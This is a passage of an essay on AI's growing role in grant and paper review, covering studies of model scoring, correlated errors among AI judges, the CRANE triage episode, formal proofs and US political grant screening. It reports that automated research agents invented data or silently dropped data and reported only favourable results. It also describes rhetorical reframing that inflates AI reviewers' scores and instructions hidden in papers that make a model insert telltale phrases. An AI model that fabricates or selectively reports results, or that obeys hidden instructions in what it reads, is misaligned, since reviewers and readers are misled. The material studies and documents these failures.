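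Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, tested six models on 2,267 applications to four British funding calls from 2023, two in the social sciences and two in engineering and physical sciences. Academic reviewers had already scored individual proposals from 1 to 6, and funding panel members had then scored the shortlisted proposals from 0 to 10.

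The measure of agreement was rank correlation, which compares the order in which two judges place the proposals and ignores the scores. It is 1 if the orders match, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If one reviewer ranks five proposals A, B, C, D, E and another C, D, A, B, E, the rank correlation is 0.2. Comparing raw scores would have been misleading, because the models gave most proposals similar and rather generous scores.

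The best model was Google's Gemma 3 27B, whose scores Thelwall and colleagues averaged over ten runs. It had a rank correlation of 0.19 with individual reviewers, compared with 0.24 between reviewers. Its correlation with individual panellists was 0.14, compared with 0.38 between panellists. So the model was only slightly worse than a human reviewer at predicting another reviewer's ranking, but much worse than a panellist at predicting another panellist's.

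The comparison with panellists is slightly unfair to the model. The panellists had all seen the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, so a misleading review could have pushed several of them the same way. The model was given no reviews and only two sections of each application. But averaging ten runs made its scores steadier than a single person's.

If the reviewers' average score is correct, someone who used Gemma to pick the better of two proposals would be right 57 to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. But nobody knows whether it is correct, and the reviewers barely agree with one another, which makes their scores a poor standard for judging a model.

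These results also provide little evidence about the best AI systems of 2026. To keep the applications confidential, the funder required models that could run on a secure computer without internet access. This ruled out the leading commercial models, and the largest downloadable ones needed expensive equipment. An earlier test, *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026), had similar limits. It used Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994. Gemma's rank correlation with the experts reached 0.33 when the model read only titles and summaries. This was about half the correlation between reviewers.

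*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a worrying result from GPT-4o, a larger but now outdated model. In a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals, human judges tended to select the proposals that people had rated as more novel, and GPT-4o did not. If newer models also fail to favor novel proposals, funders who use them to reject proposals would lose some of the mavericks who start new lines of work. Nobody appears to have published a test of the leading 2026 models on a large set of national grant applications.

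### Stronger models as reviewers of papers

Researchers have tested stronger models on papers, which are easier to obtain than confidential proposals. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, gave GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro the original manuscripts of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The models could also read the supplementary files and computer code. Forty-five scientists then spent 469 hours rating 2,960 separate criticisms from the human and AI reviews.

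The scientists rated 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, important and well supported, compared with 48% for the best human reviewer of each paper and 36% for the worst. However, 86% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct, compared with 92% of the best human reviewer's. The comparison may favour the models, because they could make at most five criticisms of each paper, while human reviewers made nearly nine on average and often included small points. All 82 papers were later published in good journals, so the study can't show how well the models would detect a seriously flawed paper.

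The AI reviewers' criticisms also overlapped more than the human reviewers' did. When Kim and colleagues paired criticisms from two different AI reviewers of the same paper, about 21% of the pairs made the same point, compared with 3% for two humans and about 5% for an AI and a human. Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel therefore keeps most of the panel's variety, but a panel of three AI reviewers would lose much of it. About a quarter of the AI criticisms matched nothing that any human had raised, and 82% of these were correct, which is good evidence that a single AI reviewer can find errors that people miss.

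### Helping human reviewers

AI can also comment on the reviews instead of the papers. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, ran a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference. An AI system read about half of 44,831 reviews, chosen at random, along with the papers they assessed. It then privately suggested how the reviewers could make vague comments more specific, correct misunderstandings or rephrase rude remarks. The system was not supposed to add its own criticisms, and reviewers could ignore its suggestions.

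Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Two researchers compared 100 pairs of original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. These pairs came from reviewers who had accepted most of the suggestions, so the result may not hold for reviewers who accepted fewer.

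The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review chosen for feedback and 30.8% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial shows that AI can make reviews clearer, but not that it leads to better decisions.

The organisers of another conference, ICML 2026, randomly assigned some reviewers to a rule that banned language models or to one that allowed limited help. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* reports that the choice of rule had almost no effect on scores or decisions. But many reviewers broke the ban, and 36.5% of those under the permissive rule admitted using a model in a forbidden way. The experiment therefore tested the effect of the rules more than the effect of using AI.

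### When the wording changes the verdict

A reviewer should give the same score to the same science, however the authors present it. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI reviewers do this, using 120 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. They instructed AI systems to reword the papers without changing the methods or findings, and five AI reviewers scored all 4,080 reworded versions.

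Framing alone raised average scores by up to 0.93 points on a ten-point scale, although most effects were much smaller. Presenting a paper's novelty more cautiously lowered its score by about 0.35 points on average. This could harm error correction by giving authors a reason to overstate uncertain results. Telling the AI reviewers to be strict and ignore presentation lowered their scores by 1.36 points but did not consistently make them less sensitive to wording. No human reviewers scored the reworded papers, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been less affected by the wording.

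In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) found that rewriting papers with AI raised AI reviewers' scores by 0.45 points on average and made the papers more alike. If all authors rewrite their papers to please AI reviewers, scientists could end up writing the same way even when they study different things. Experiments cited by Liu and colleagues show that people can also manipulate AI reviewers into approving unsound papers.

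### Whether AI judges favour AI-written papers

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, examined more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from machine-learning conferences to see whether reviewers who used AI favoured AI-assisted papers. At first, the data seemed to show such favouritism. At ICLR, reviewers who used AI scored papers written without AI about 0.25 points higher than other reviewers did, and AI-assisted papers about 0.63 points higher.

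The difference disappeared once Sharma and colleagues accounted for the papers' quality. Reviewers who used AI were lenient towards weak papers in general, and a larger share of the AI-assisted papers were weak. Reviews written entirely by AI hardly distinguished weak papers from strong ones. Such leniency would damage error correction even without favouritism.

*LLM-REVal* (2025) reports the opposite result from a simulation in which AI systems wrote whole papers. AI reviewers scored these papers above matched human ones. Human judges then checked the 15 pairs where the AI reviewers had favoured the AI paper most strongly. They preferred the human paper in 57% of cases (17 judgements) and the AI paper in 33% (10 judgements), but this is a small sample. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because AI reviewers may favour papers written entirely by AI without favouring real papers that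 an AI helped to write.

AI reviewers may also favour work from well-known authors and elite institutions. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) cites experiments that found this bias. Human reviewers have it too, but they don't all favour the same people. If many journals used one model, an unknown author would face the same bias at each of them.

### How many judges a panel of models is worth

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured shared errors on a simpler task. They asked models which of two chatbot answers was better and compared each choice with a trusted label. Ten judges, made from five small models with two sets of instructions each, had an average error correlation of 0.21. By the formula for reviewers with correlated errors, the ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

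Stronger models shared more of their errors. The table gives the results for 400 pairs of answers. The first three leading models are GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three leading models | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
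| Six leading models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Six leading and five small models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

If two judges are each wrong about 8 pairs in 100 and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same pair less than once in 100. At the rate Hossain and colleagues measured, both would be wrong about five times in 100. Models from different companies made errors about as correlated as those of three Gemini models, so mixing companies did not help. Adding small models made the panel's errors more independent, but the three leading models still had the most accurate majority. A funder who wants the fewest mistakes should therefore not add weak judges just because their mistakes are different.

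Other studies also find shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accurate models share more of their errors than weak ones. Unlike Hossain and colleagues, it finds that models from the same developer share even more. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that language models' errors also correlate with those of a different kind of AI judge.

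Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the labels. If four of every 100 labels were wrong, three perfect judges would all appear to make the same four errors. Label mistakes matter more for strong models, which make fewer real errors. Baumann and colleagues' result for paper reviews is harder to explain away because it doesn't depend on labels. AI scores had a correlation of 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores, although this comparison can't show whether the people or the models were right.

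### Flaws that a finished paper hides

Reviewers usually see only the finished paper. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested whether the paper is enough to judge research done by AI. They gave an invented task to two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and a later version of The AI Scientist, so that neither could rely on answers from its training data. The systems had to develop a program that learned hidden rules for accepting or rejecting rows of coloured shapes.

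Luo and colleagues looked for four flaws: choosing convenient datasets, using test data in training, choosing misleading measures of success, and reporting only the results that looked best. They found no use of test data in training and no deliberate misuse of measures. But both systems sometimes invented data or used only part of the data they were given, without saying so in the paper.

Both systems also used results on the final test to decide which experiments to report, so a lucky result can look like a discovery. If 20 useless methods each have a 5% chance of doing well, at least one will do well about 64% of the time. A reader who sees only that one cannot know that 19 others were tried.

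An AI auditor that read only the papers judged whether they were flawed with 51% accuracy, about as good as guessing. When it also had the systems' logs and code, its accuracy rose to 74%. Liu and colleagues report 54% and 82% for a later version of the audit. A human expert might have done better from the papers alone, but could not have seen an experiment that the paper left out. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require logs and code for research that AI carries out. An AI system can record everything it does, so reviewers could check its work more thoroughly than they can usually check human work.

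Liu and colleagues mathematically model what happens if reviewers don't do such checks. In the model, AI makes conventional papers easy to produce, so reviewers have more to read and judge more superficially, which rewards conventional papers. A field can settle into this state or into one with exploratory research and careful review, depending on where it starts. The numbers are illustrative, so the model shows only that a field could get stuck this way.

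### Proofs that a computer can check

The best evidence that AI can strengthen error correction comes from mathematics. Lean is a computer language in which people or AI systems can write proofs in full detail. A program called the kernel then checks whether each step follows from the axioms and the earlier steps. It rejects a false step no matter how elegant the prose is or how famous the author is.

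In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. This theorem lists the basic building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). The company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, and the project produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

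The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. A more serious one was in an argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key part of the classification. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues describe this error, which they avoided by taking another route, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true although its published proof was wrong. Specialists had been free to criticise that proof, but that didn't give them time to recheck 15,000 pages.

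AI can also find mistakes without Lean if a person can check what it reports. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, the mathematician Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. It flagged mistakes in five, including one of his own, and he confirmed all five. He could not say how many mistakes it had missed, but even an unreliable AI is useful for this when an expert can quickly dismiss false alarms.

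A Lean proof guarantees only the statement written in Lean. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that AI can change the meaning of an argument while translating it. The paper examines OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down. The Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. If the Lean statement is the right one, its proof still settles the question, but it does not show that the written argument is sound. People therefore have to compare the two statements, and also the two arguments if they want to rely on the written argument.

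Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, recommends further tests when AI has written the code. It notes that nobody had yet run these tests systematically on the 722 papers OpenAI released in October 2026, about 45% of which came with Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is what we would expect if Lean catches such errors, but three retractions with the same cause are weak evidence.

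Checking works so well in mathematics because Lean's kernel doesn't share the models' errors. If three models all accept the same false step, the kernel will still reject it. Experiments can provide a similar check in other fields. If several models wrongly predict that a material will conduct electricity, a laboratory can make the material and measure the current, and the models' agreement won't affect the reading. This is slower and less certain than checking a proof, because the sample may be impure or the instrument faulty.

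No comparable test exists for judging whether a question is worth studying. Funders can see how the projects they chose turned out, but success may take decades, and a good idea can fail through bad luck. Since rejected proposals leave no results to check, a mistake that several models share could continue for years.

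## Funders and conferences that already use AI to decide

In the summer of 2026, a British research network let an AI system reject proposals that no person had read. Other funders and conferences have given AI smaller roles or banned it from judging. In the United States, officials have used a chatbot to help apply a political test to grants.

### CRANE's triage

The Cyber Security Research and Networking Environment (CRANE) is a network of cybersecurity researchers based at the University of Oxford. It received £6 million from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, part of UKRI, according to UKRI's *Cybersecurity network to make the UK safer and more resilient*. In June 2026, CRANE invited its members to apply for small grants of up to £50,000 per project, from a total of about £580,000 (CRANE, 2026).

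Applicants for the largest grants could write up to 4,000 words. CRANE promised them reviewers from its own membership and an award panel. It warned that it might use AI tools "in initial assessment of proposals", but said that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and that the panel would make the final ranking decisions. An applicant could reasonably have concluded that a person would read every proposal. CRANE did not mention that an AI might reject some proposals, and it described no way to appeal.

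On 25 September Times Higher Education reported that AI had rejected half the proposals before any person saw them. This may not have broken the promise about final rankings, since the panel could still rank the other half, but the promise did not help applicants whose proposals never reached the panel. One of the research topics in CRANE's call was how to keep meaningful human control and avoid automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too readily.

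Academics criticised UKRI as well as the network. Ten days after the first report, Times Higher Education reported that CRANE would review all the applications again, including those the AI had let through. By 3 December CRANE had posted nothing about the triage or the second review on its *Calls and Funding* page.

Criticism without penalty worked in this case. In 1929 four Soviet specialists were also free to ask for tests of vernalization, but officials ignored them. CRANE's critics, by contrast, had a newspaper to report their complaints and a public funder that cared about its reputation with researchers. They probably had little to fear from CRANE, which distributes a tiny share of British research money. Researchers might be slower to criticize a national funder on which their laboratories depend.

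The critics also had to know that an AI had made the decisions. A rejection letter can look the same whether a person or a program made the choice, so secret triage might have continued for years. The protest corrected a procedure that researchers thought unacceptable, but it did not show that the AI had chosen badly. Researchers might have objected just as strongly to an AI that had picked the right half.

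### A screen that people check

The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona also screens biomedical proposals with AI, but people check the ones it marks for rejection. Nature's *When AI rejects your grant proposal* describes the system, which uses three algorithms trained on successful past applications to identify proposals unlikely to win funding. In one round, it flagged 122 of 714 proposals. Two human reviewers reinstated 46 and rejected the other 76. The foundation then sent the remaining 638 to specialists and funded 34.

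The reviewers therefore overruled the AI on 46 proposals, or 38% of those it flagged. The AI was not necessarily wrong about all 46, since most proposals that reached the specialists also failed. If the reinstated proposals did as well as the average, two or three of them won. Even if the AI and the reviewers had chosen the 76 final rejections at random, the foundation would have lost only about four winners. A light screen with a human check can save some work while losing few winners, at least in a single round.

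The harm could grow over several rounds. If the system rejects an unusual kind of proposal, that kind will be missing from the next set of winners, and a system retrained on those winners will be even less likely to favour it. This is an example of performativity, in which predictions tend to come true because people act on them. The two reviewers can interrupt this process only if they judge the flagged proposals afresh.

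The Innovation and Research Caucus's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Evaluation* (2025), an evidence review for UKRI, recommends AI for administrative tasks such as pre-screening and classifying applications, but advises against using it for peer review or final funding decisions. CRANE's case shows that these uses are hard to keep separate. Checking whether a budget is under £50,000 is administrative, but a program that decides which half of the proposals reviewers should read is doing peer review and making the final decision on the half it rejects.

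### UKRI's reforms

UKRI announced its own changes to grant assessment on 10 September, two weeks before the CRANE story appeared. It had good reason to want faster decisions. According to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*, the number of grants UKRI funds has halved in seven years, while applications have risen by more than 80%. Together, these two trends would cut a 36% success rate to 10%.

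UKRI receives 16,000 applications a year. In 2025–26, it took a median of 195 days to process applications for projects that researchers proposed themselves, and it wants to cut this to 90 days by 2031, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* (2026). Grove reports in *Research funders 'flooded with AI-assisted applications'* that applications to 12 funders have risen by an average of 57% since 2022. AI is only part of the cause. Salmon points out that tighter budgets also push researchers and universities to apply for more grants.

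Only one of UKRI's eight measures uses AI to assess applications, and it starts with a trial on past applications, where a mistake can't deprive anyone of a grant. Most of the others reduce the number of applications or change who judges them. UKRI will work with universities to limit applications to popular calls, and it will put its money for government priorities into larger, longer grants. It will interview applicants for riskier awards and let programme directors choose assessment methods that suit each call. It is also testing weighted criteria and an initial triage in which its own staff can reject applications.

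The remaining measure is distributed peer review, in which applicants assess one another's proposals. In a pilot, it cut the time from deadline to decision by 53% to 65%. Applicants have a reason to mark down their rivals, but the method brings in many judges with different training and experience. By the formula for correlated errors, this variety can be more useful than several runs of one model.

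Some of the measures could narrow research even without AI. When universities choose which proposals to submit, UKRI never sees the rest. Salmon cites a warning from an earlier review of funders' methods that universities may be less experienced at selection and may introduce more bias. Larger grants save reviewers' time but fund fewer projects. Hetan Shah, head of the British Academy, said that in the humanities and social sciences "bigger isn't always better". Couch (2026), in *Understanding Changes to the UKRI Funding Strategy*, asks which researchers the changes will squeeze out.

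Staff triage most closely resembles what CRANE did, because staff may reject a proposal before any specialist reads it. Staff can at least explain their decisions to applicants, and different staff members will make different mistakes. But an official rushing to sort 200 proposals may not judge them better than a program would. Thelwall and colleagues found that AI scores were only weakly related to experts' scores, but still thought AI might help identify the weakest proposals.

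### The European rule against delegation

The European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's funder of researcher-led basic science, has taken a stricter approach. *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (ERC, March 2026) forbids reviewers to delegate any part of the evaluation to AI. They may not ask an AI to assess a proposal's methods or novelty, to draft a review that they then edit, or to summarize a proposal so that they can avoid reading all of it.

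The ERC gives two reasons for banning reviewers from delegating the assessment of proposals to AI. Understanding the proposal is a core part of a reviewer's job, and a reviewer who relies on a summary is no longer judging what the applicant wrote. Proposals are also confidential, so uploading one to a service such as ChatGPT discloses it to the company that runs it and may break data protection rules. A model on the reviewer's own computer avoids the second problem but not the first, so the ban still applies. Reviewers may use AI to translate or polish what they have written, as long as they disclose nothing from the proposal and the AI adds no arguments. They may also use it to look up information on the proposal's topic.

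The distinction between language and judgement makes sense as a protection against correlated errors. Five reviewers who use the same model to correct their grammar still have five opinions, but if they all read the same model's summary, and it leaves out the one unusual experiment that makes the project worthwhile, they may all miss it.

But the rule also stops reviewers from asking an AI, after they finish a review, whether they missed anything important. Kim and colleagues' experiment on *Nature* papers suggests that this would often be useful, because most of the AI criticisms that no human reviewer had raised were correct. The ERC seems willing to let some errors go unnoticed so that reviewers' judgements remain their own.

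The rule is also hard to enforce, since nobody can see what a reviewer does at home. Under UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment*, someone who commits misconduct with AI can lose the right to apply for funding indefinitely, but this penalty deters people only if they think they might be caught. In the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission to improve recording of AI use in evaluation* (2026), Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, asks the European Commission to keep better records of how outside experts use AI when they evaluate projects. Better records would help applicants raise the kind of objection that CRANE's critics made.

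### AI reviews at conferences

Machine-learning conferences have used AI on a much larger scale than funders, partly because they receive tens of thousands of papers a year. At AAAI-26, each paper received one labelled AI review, which gave no score or recommendation. In the organisers' survey, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones on some points, including technical accuracy. The survey recorded people's opinions, so it doesn't show whether the reviews led to better decisions.

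AAAI's AI had much less power than CRANE's, which was both the first and the last to review each rejected proposal. If AAAI's AI misunderstood a paper, the human reviewers could say so, and the people making the decision knew which review was the AI's and could discount it. One model's blind spots still affected the reviews of almost 23,000 papers, but the model had no vote on any of them.

Many other AI reviews are not labeled. Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated in 2024 that language models had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews at several AI conferences. For ICLR 2026, Pangram Labs, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, estimated that AI had entirely written 21% of the reviews. The two figures do not show how fast the practice has grown, because one is a share of text and the other a share of reviews, and detection software makes mistakes.

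If about 21% of reviews are written by AI and those reviews are spread at random, roughly a fifth of papers with four reviews received at least two from AI. An editor will usually take a criticism more seriously when two reviewers make it. If both reviewers pasted the paper into the same chatbot, their agreement adds almost no evidence, but the editor has no way to know that they did.

The organisers of ICML 2026 hid instructions in the papers to catch reviewers who broke its ban on AI. The instructions would make a language model insert particular phrases into a review. The organisers rejected about 500 papers whose authors had agreed to review without AI but submitted reviews containing the phrases. This method catches only reviewers who give the model the whole file and don't read the result carefully. The number of reviewers who later admitted breaking the ban suggests that many others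 weren't caught.

### Political direction and AI in the United States

American grant policy since 2025 is a closer parallel to state-directed science because elected politicians and their appointees have taken more control of federal research. In May 2025 President Donald Trump signed the executive order "Restoring Gold Standard Science". The order cites studies that other researchers could not reproduce, falling public trust in scientists, and government advice that kept schools closed during the COVID-19 pandemic. It requires federal science to be reproducible, open about uncertainty and subject to unbiased peer review.

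Few scientists object to those standards, which resemble several of the ways science corrects itself. Critics are concerned about enforcement, because the order lets agency heads assign alleged violations to a political appointee, who could treat ordinary uncertainty as misconduct when they dislike a finding.

A second order, in August 2025, requires appointees to review new funding calls and awards and check that they fit the president's priorities. Peer reviewers' recommendations are only advisory. The administration argues that elected leaders should answer for how agencies spend public money, and that earlier grants had paid for ideological projects and unsafe research. That argument has some force, and Bernal would have agreed that somebody always chooses the priorities. But this is a move towards state direction by Polanyi's test, because scientists' judgement of merit is no longer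 final.

In *Can we compare Donald Trump's health chief to Soviet science boss*, Crease (2025) likens the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., to Lysenko. Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the government's vaccine advisory committee and cancelled nearly $500 million in mRNA vaccine contracts. He also hired a vaccine sceptic to study a link between vaccines and autism that numerous studies had failed to find, and ordered a government health agency to rewrite its website to match his views. Crease distinguishes between supporting research that may help a political agenda, as many presidents have done, and suppressing research that won't help it.

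Crease also lists important differences between the Soviet and American cases. Stalin killed and imprisoned his opponents, whereas the American government cuts its opponents' funding and dismisses them. American voters elected Trump, and elected senators confirmed Kennedy. Crease thinks Lysenko at least had some apparent science behind him. But Crease has Lysenko losing his influence by 1953, which leaves out Khrushchev's support and twelve more years of damage. The omission matters because the people Lysenko appointed did much of the lasting harm. Their nearest American equivalent would be the people who now fill the advisory committees, and it is too early to know how long they will stay or what they will change.

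The United States is also still far from capture. Private foundations, universities, companies and other countries pay for research that the federal government won't, and scientists can publish results that contradict Health Secretary Kennedy. Crease mentions that Kennedy sought the retraction of a 2025 vaccine study that contradicted his views on autism. No journal in Moscow would have printed an equivalent study in 1949.

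In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities ended more than 1,400 grants, telling recipients that it was redirecting its money to serve the president's agenda. According to filings in a lawsuit that scholarly associations brought over the cuts, staff from the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting office, had given ChatGPT short descriptions of grants and asked whether each related "at all" to diversity, equity and inclusion. They told it to begin with yes or no and give an explanation in fewer than 120 characters. The projects it flagged included a new heating and cooling system for a museum.

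The AI reduced the work of applying the political test, but it did not choose the test, and officials could have ended the grants without it. The Moscow physicists who searched their rivals' books for idealism had to do the reading themselves. A chatbot can apply a crude test to a thousand projects in an afternoon, and its one-line explanations may make the results look carefully considered. The phrase "at all" also made the AI more likely to find a connection in almost any project.

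The correction again came from outside the agency. In July 2025 a federal judge temporarily blocked the cancellation of grants to members of the Authors Guild, a writers' association, finding that the government had probably punished them for their viewpoints. Soviet geneticists had no court that could block such decisions. But lawsuits are slow, and a scholar may have had to dismiss an assistant or abandon a project long before a ruling.

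The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, combines state direction with AI more deliberately. Under the order, the Department of Energy must bring together federal datasets, supercomputers and AI models in one platform, where AI agents can test hypotheses and automate experiments. The order gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 nationally important challenges in science and technology. The administration compares the mission's urgency to the Manhattan Project's and wants faster progress in fields such as energy, materials and biotechnology.

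The comparison is fair in at least one respect, since officials choose the problems but don't dictate the answers. A common platform could help catch errors if it lets more researchers check one another's data. It could also draw many laboratories towards questions that suit the same datasets and models, as AI tools already seem to do. This would matter less if other federal grants still went to questions outside the list, but under the August order those grants also have to fit the president's priorities.

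### The proposals nobody follows

None of these cases shows whether AI made funding decisions better or worse, because funders rarely track what happens to the work they turn down. CRANE could provide some evidence, because it has committed to keeping records of its decisions until March 2030 and could compare the AI's rejections with the second review. Suppose it received 100 proposals and its reviewers, without knowing what the AI had decided, chose 12. If the AI had rejected 50 proposals at random, about six of the 12 would be among them. If none of the 12 were among the AI's 50 rejections, using the AI would have halved the reviewers' reading without changing which proposals they chose.

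Even that would measure only whether the AI agreed with the reviewers, who often disagree with one another. UKRI's trial on past applications has a similar limit, since an AI that copied every mistake the panels made would get a perfect score. The trial can show which successful projects an AI would have rejected, because those projects left results, but it can't easily show which good projects the AI would have saved from rejection, because most of them never happened.

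The known cases are also a biased sample. CRANE became news because people found out and complained. A funder whose staff quietly follow an AI's ranking would not make the news, so protest probably looks more effective than it is.

Trattner and LaRosa point out that a good question can be clear long before the means to study it exist, and that somebody has to pay for the work in between. If nobody does, the researcher may never apply, in which case the loss won't appear in any funder's count of rejections.

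## Whether the comparison between state control and AI control holds

AI could narrow science unintentionally or deliberately. Whole fields could drift towards the same questions because researchers and funders consult models that share the same biases. A government or company could also use AI to impose priorities it already has. The histories of state-directed science apply directly to this deliberate narrowing, which is the same kind of direction with less spending on staff. They apply to unintentional narrowing only if people can lose their independent judgement without being forced to give it up.

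### Governments and companies that use AI as an instrument

The American humanities grants are a clear case of deliberate use, because officials found ChatGPT's answers convenient but did not feel bound by them. ChatGPT flagged 1,057 of the 1,163 grants that officials put to it, and officials kept 42, according to Fortune (2026). They must therefore have ended at least 64 of the 106 grants that ChatGPT had not flagged.

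Government lawyers later argued that any sorting of grants by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* (Collins, 2026) reports that Judge Colleen McMahon rejected this argument in May 2026. She called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument" and permanently barred the administration from ending the grants. Blaming software was a new excuse, unavailable to the Soviet minister who ordered universities to dismiss geneticists in 1948.

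American medical research has a similar screen, which may be no more than a word search. The NIH (2025) instructs its institutes to begin by running a text-analysis tool on each award to find terms associated with grants that don't fit the agency's priorities. Flagged grants get no new money until staff have dealt with every mismatch with those priorities, according to NOTUS's *NIH Pauses New Funding for Grants That Include ‘Health Equity,’ ‘Structural Racism’*. In GovExec's *‘Highly problematic for a thousand reasons’* (2026), NIH employees say nobody has given them the list of terms. Soviet biologists, by contrast, could read the approved doctrine in *Pravda*. Applicants who have to guess which terms will be flagged may avoid more topics than officials meant to discourage.

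The White House may extend such checks to other agencies. Its budget director, Russell Vought, told Congress that his office was working on technology, including AI, to help keep grants in line with the president's agenda, according to FedScoop's *OMB eyes AI tool to flag grants*. He said that officials would still make the decisions. In May 2026 the same office proposed rules that would give political appointees the final say on research grants (Vergano, 2026, *White House proposes new rules giving political appointees final say*). The rules would also restrict work with foreign scientists, and they had drawn nearly 500,000 public comments by late July (Song, 2026, *How Trump’s “America First” Administration Could Shut U.S. Scientists Out*). If the rules take effect, they will weaken two correction mechanisms (having several patrons and comparison with work done elsewhere), whether or not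 anyone uses AI to apply them.

A company that sold a research assistant to thousands of laboratories could do something similar less visibly, by training the assistant to favor questions that suited the company's other products. Users would see only a list of sensible suggestions. Nobody appears to have caught a company doing this, but it would be hard to detect.

### Choosing problems and finding patrons

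Soviet officials ended the independent choice of problems in genetics by ordering institutes to rebuild their research plans around Michurinist biology. AI could weaken that independence through its suggestions, since models from different companies generate hypotheses almost as similar as one model's repeated answers. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) gives an earlier example of a convenient tool influencing what researchers study. When online studies became popular in social science, questionnaires became more common than measurements of behaviour because they were easy to put online, although researchers were still free to measure behaviour.

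AI can also widen the range of ideas that scientists explore. Jimenez and colleagues point out that scientists rely on intuition to pick a few promising theories from an enormous number of possible ones, leaving most unexplored. In one demonstration, their system, Denario, found the hidden symmetries that keep certain alternative theories of gravity free of a known defect. Researchers can also ignore an AI's suggestion and keep their jobs, which Soviet geneticists could not do with the decree of August 1948.

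Lysenko removed alternative patrons by putting his allies in charge of almost every research centre. Ten funders that screen applications with the same model would be nearly as bad for the kind of proposal the model rates poorly, even though each has its own money and board. But any of the ten could stop using the model without asking the others. Cheap assessment might also increase the number of funders, because a small charity that could never afford expert reviewers could now run a grant competition.

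### Criticism and replication

The Soviet state silenced critics with dismissal, prison and execution. AI does none of these things, and it can make criticism easier and safer. Outsiders tend to stay away from a field that a famous scientist dominates, but an AI reviewer has no career for that scientist to damage. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes AI review as "beginning to get quite good" and introduces a test with 100 planted errors to see which ones AI reviewers catch.

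But criticism corrects errors only if people pay attention to it. Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviews of the same paper were about 9 to 10% more similar to one another than human reviews were, and that AI reviews of different papers were 4 to 40% more similar. Some of the AI criticism may therefore be stock complaints that would fit almost any paper. Authors who keep receiving the same complaint will learn to skip it, even when it matters.

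Soviet officials made replication pointless when they ordered farms to chill their seed without waiting for trials. Elsewhere, the usual obstacle is that repeating a study takes a lot of time and earns little recognition, and AI could remove much of that burden. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) tested how well ten models could reproduce published research in several disciplines. The best, GPT-6 Astra, scored 59% with credit for partial progress, but it fully completed only 14% of the reproductions. Each attempt took it about six hours. Average partial-credit scores ranged from 34% in radio-frequency filter design to 84% in computational materials science.

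At these rates, the AI fails so often that a failed reproduction is very weak evidence against a paper, though a successful one is useful evidence for it. Even so, a journal could now try to reproduce every computational paper it receives, which no journal could have afforded with human staff.

### Comparison abroad and tests in practice

A popular AI model could do more harm than Lysenko in one respect, because it could influence scientists in more countries. Lysenko's authority ended at the borders of the socialist countries, and American geneticists could see what was wrong with his book because they had not learned their biology from him. If laboratories in Boston, Moscow and Beijing all take advice from similar models, scientists who visit a foreign laboratory will no longer encounter different assumptions, even if no government restricts the visits. AI also translates papers and finds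 obscure ones, so scientists can read more foreign work than ever. Whether this makes up for the loss depends on whether they still disagree with what they read.

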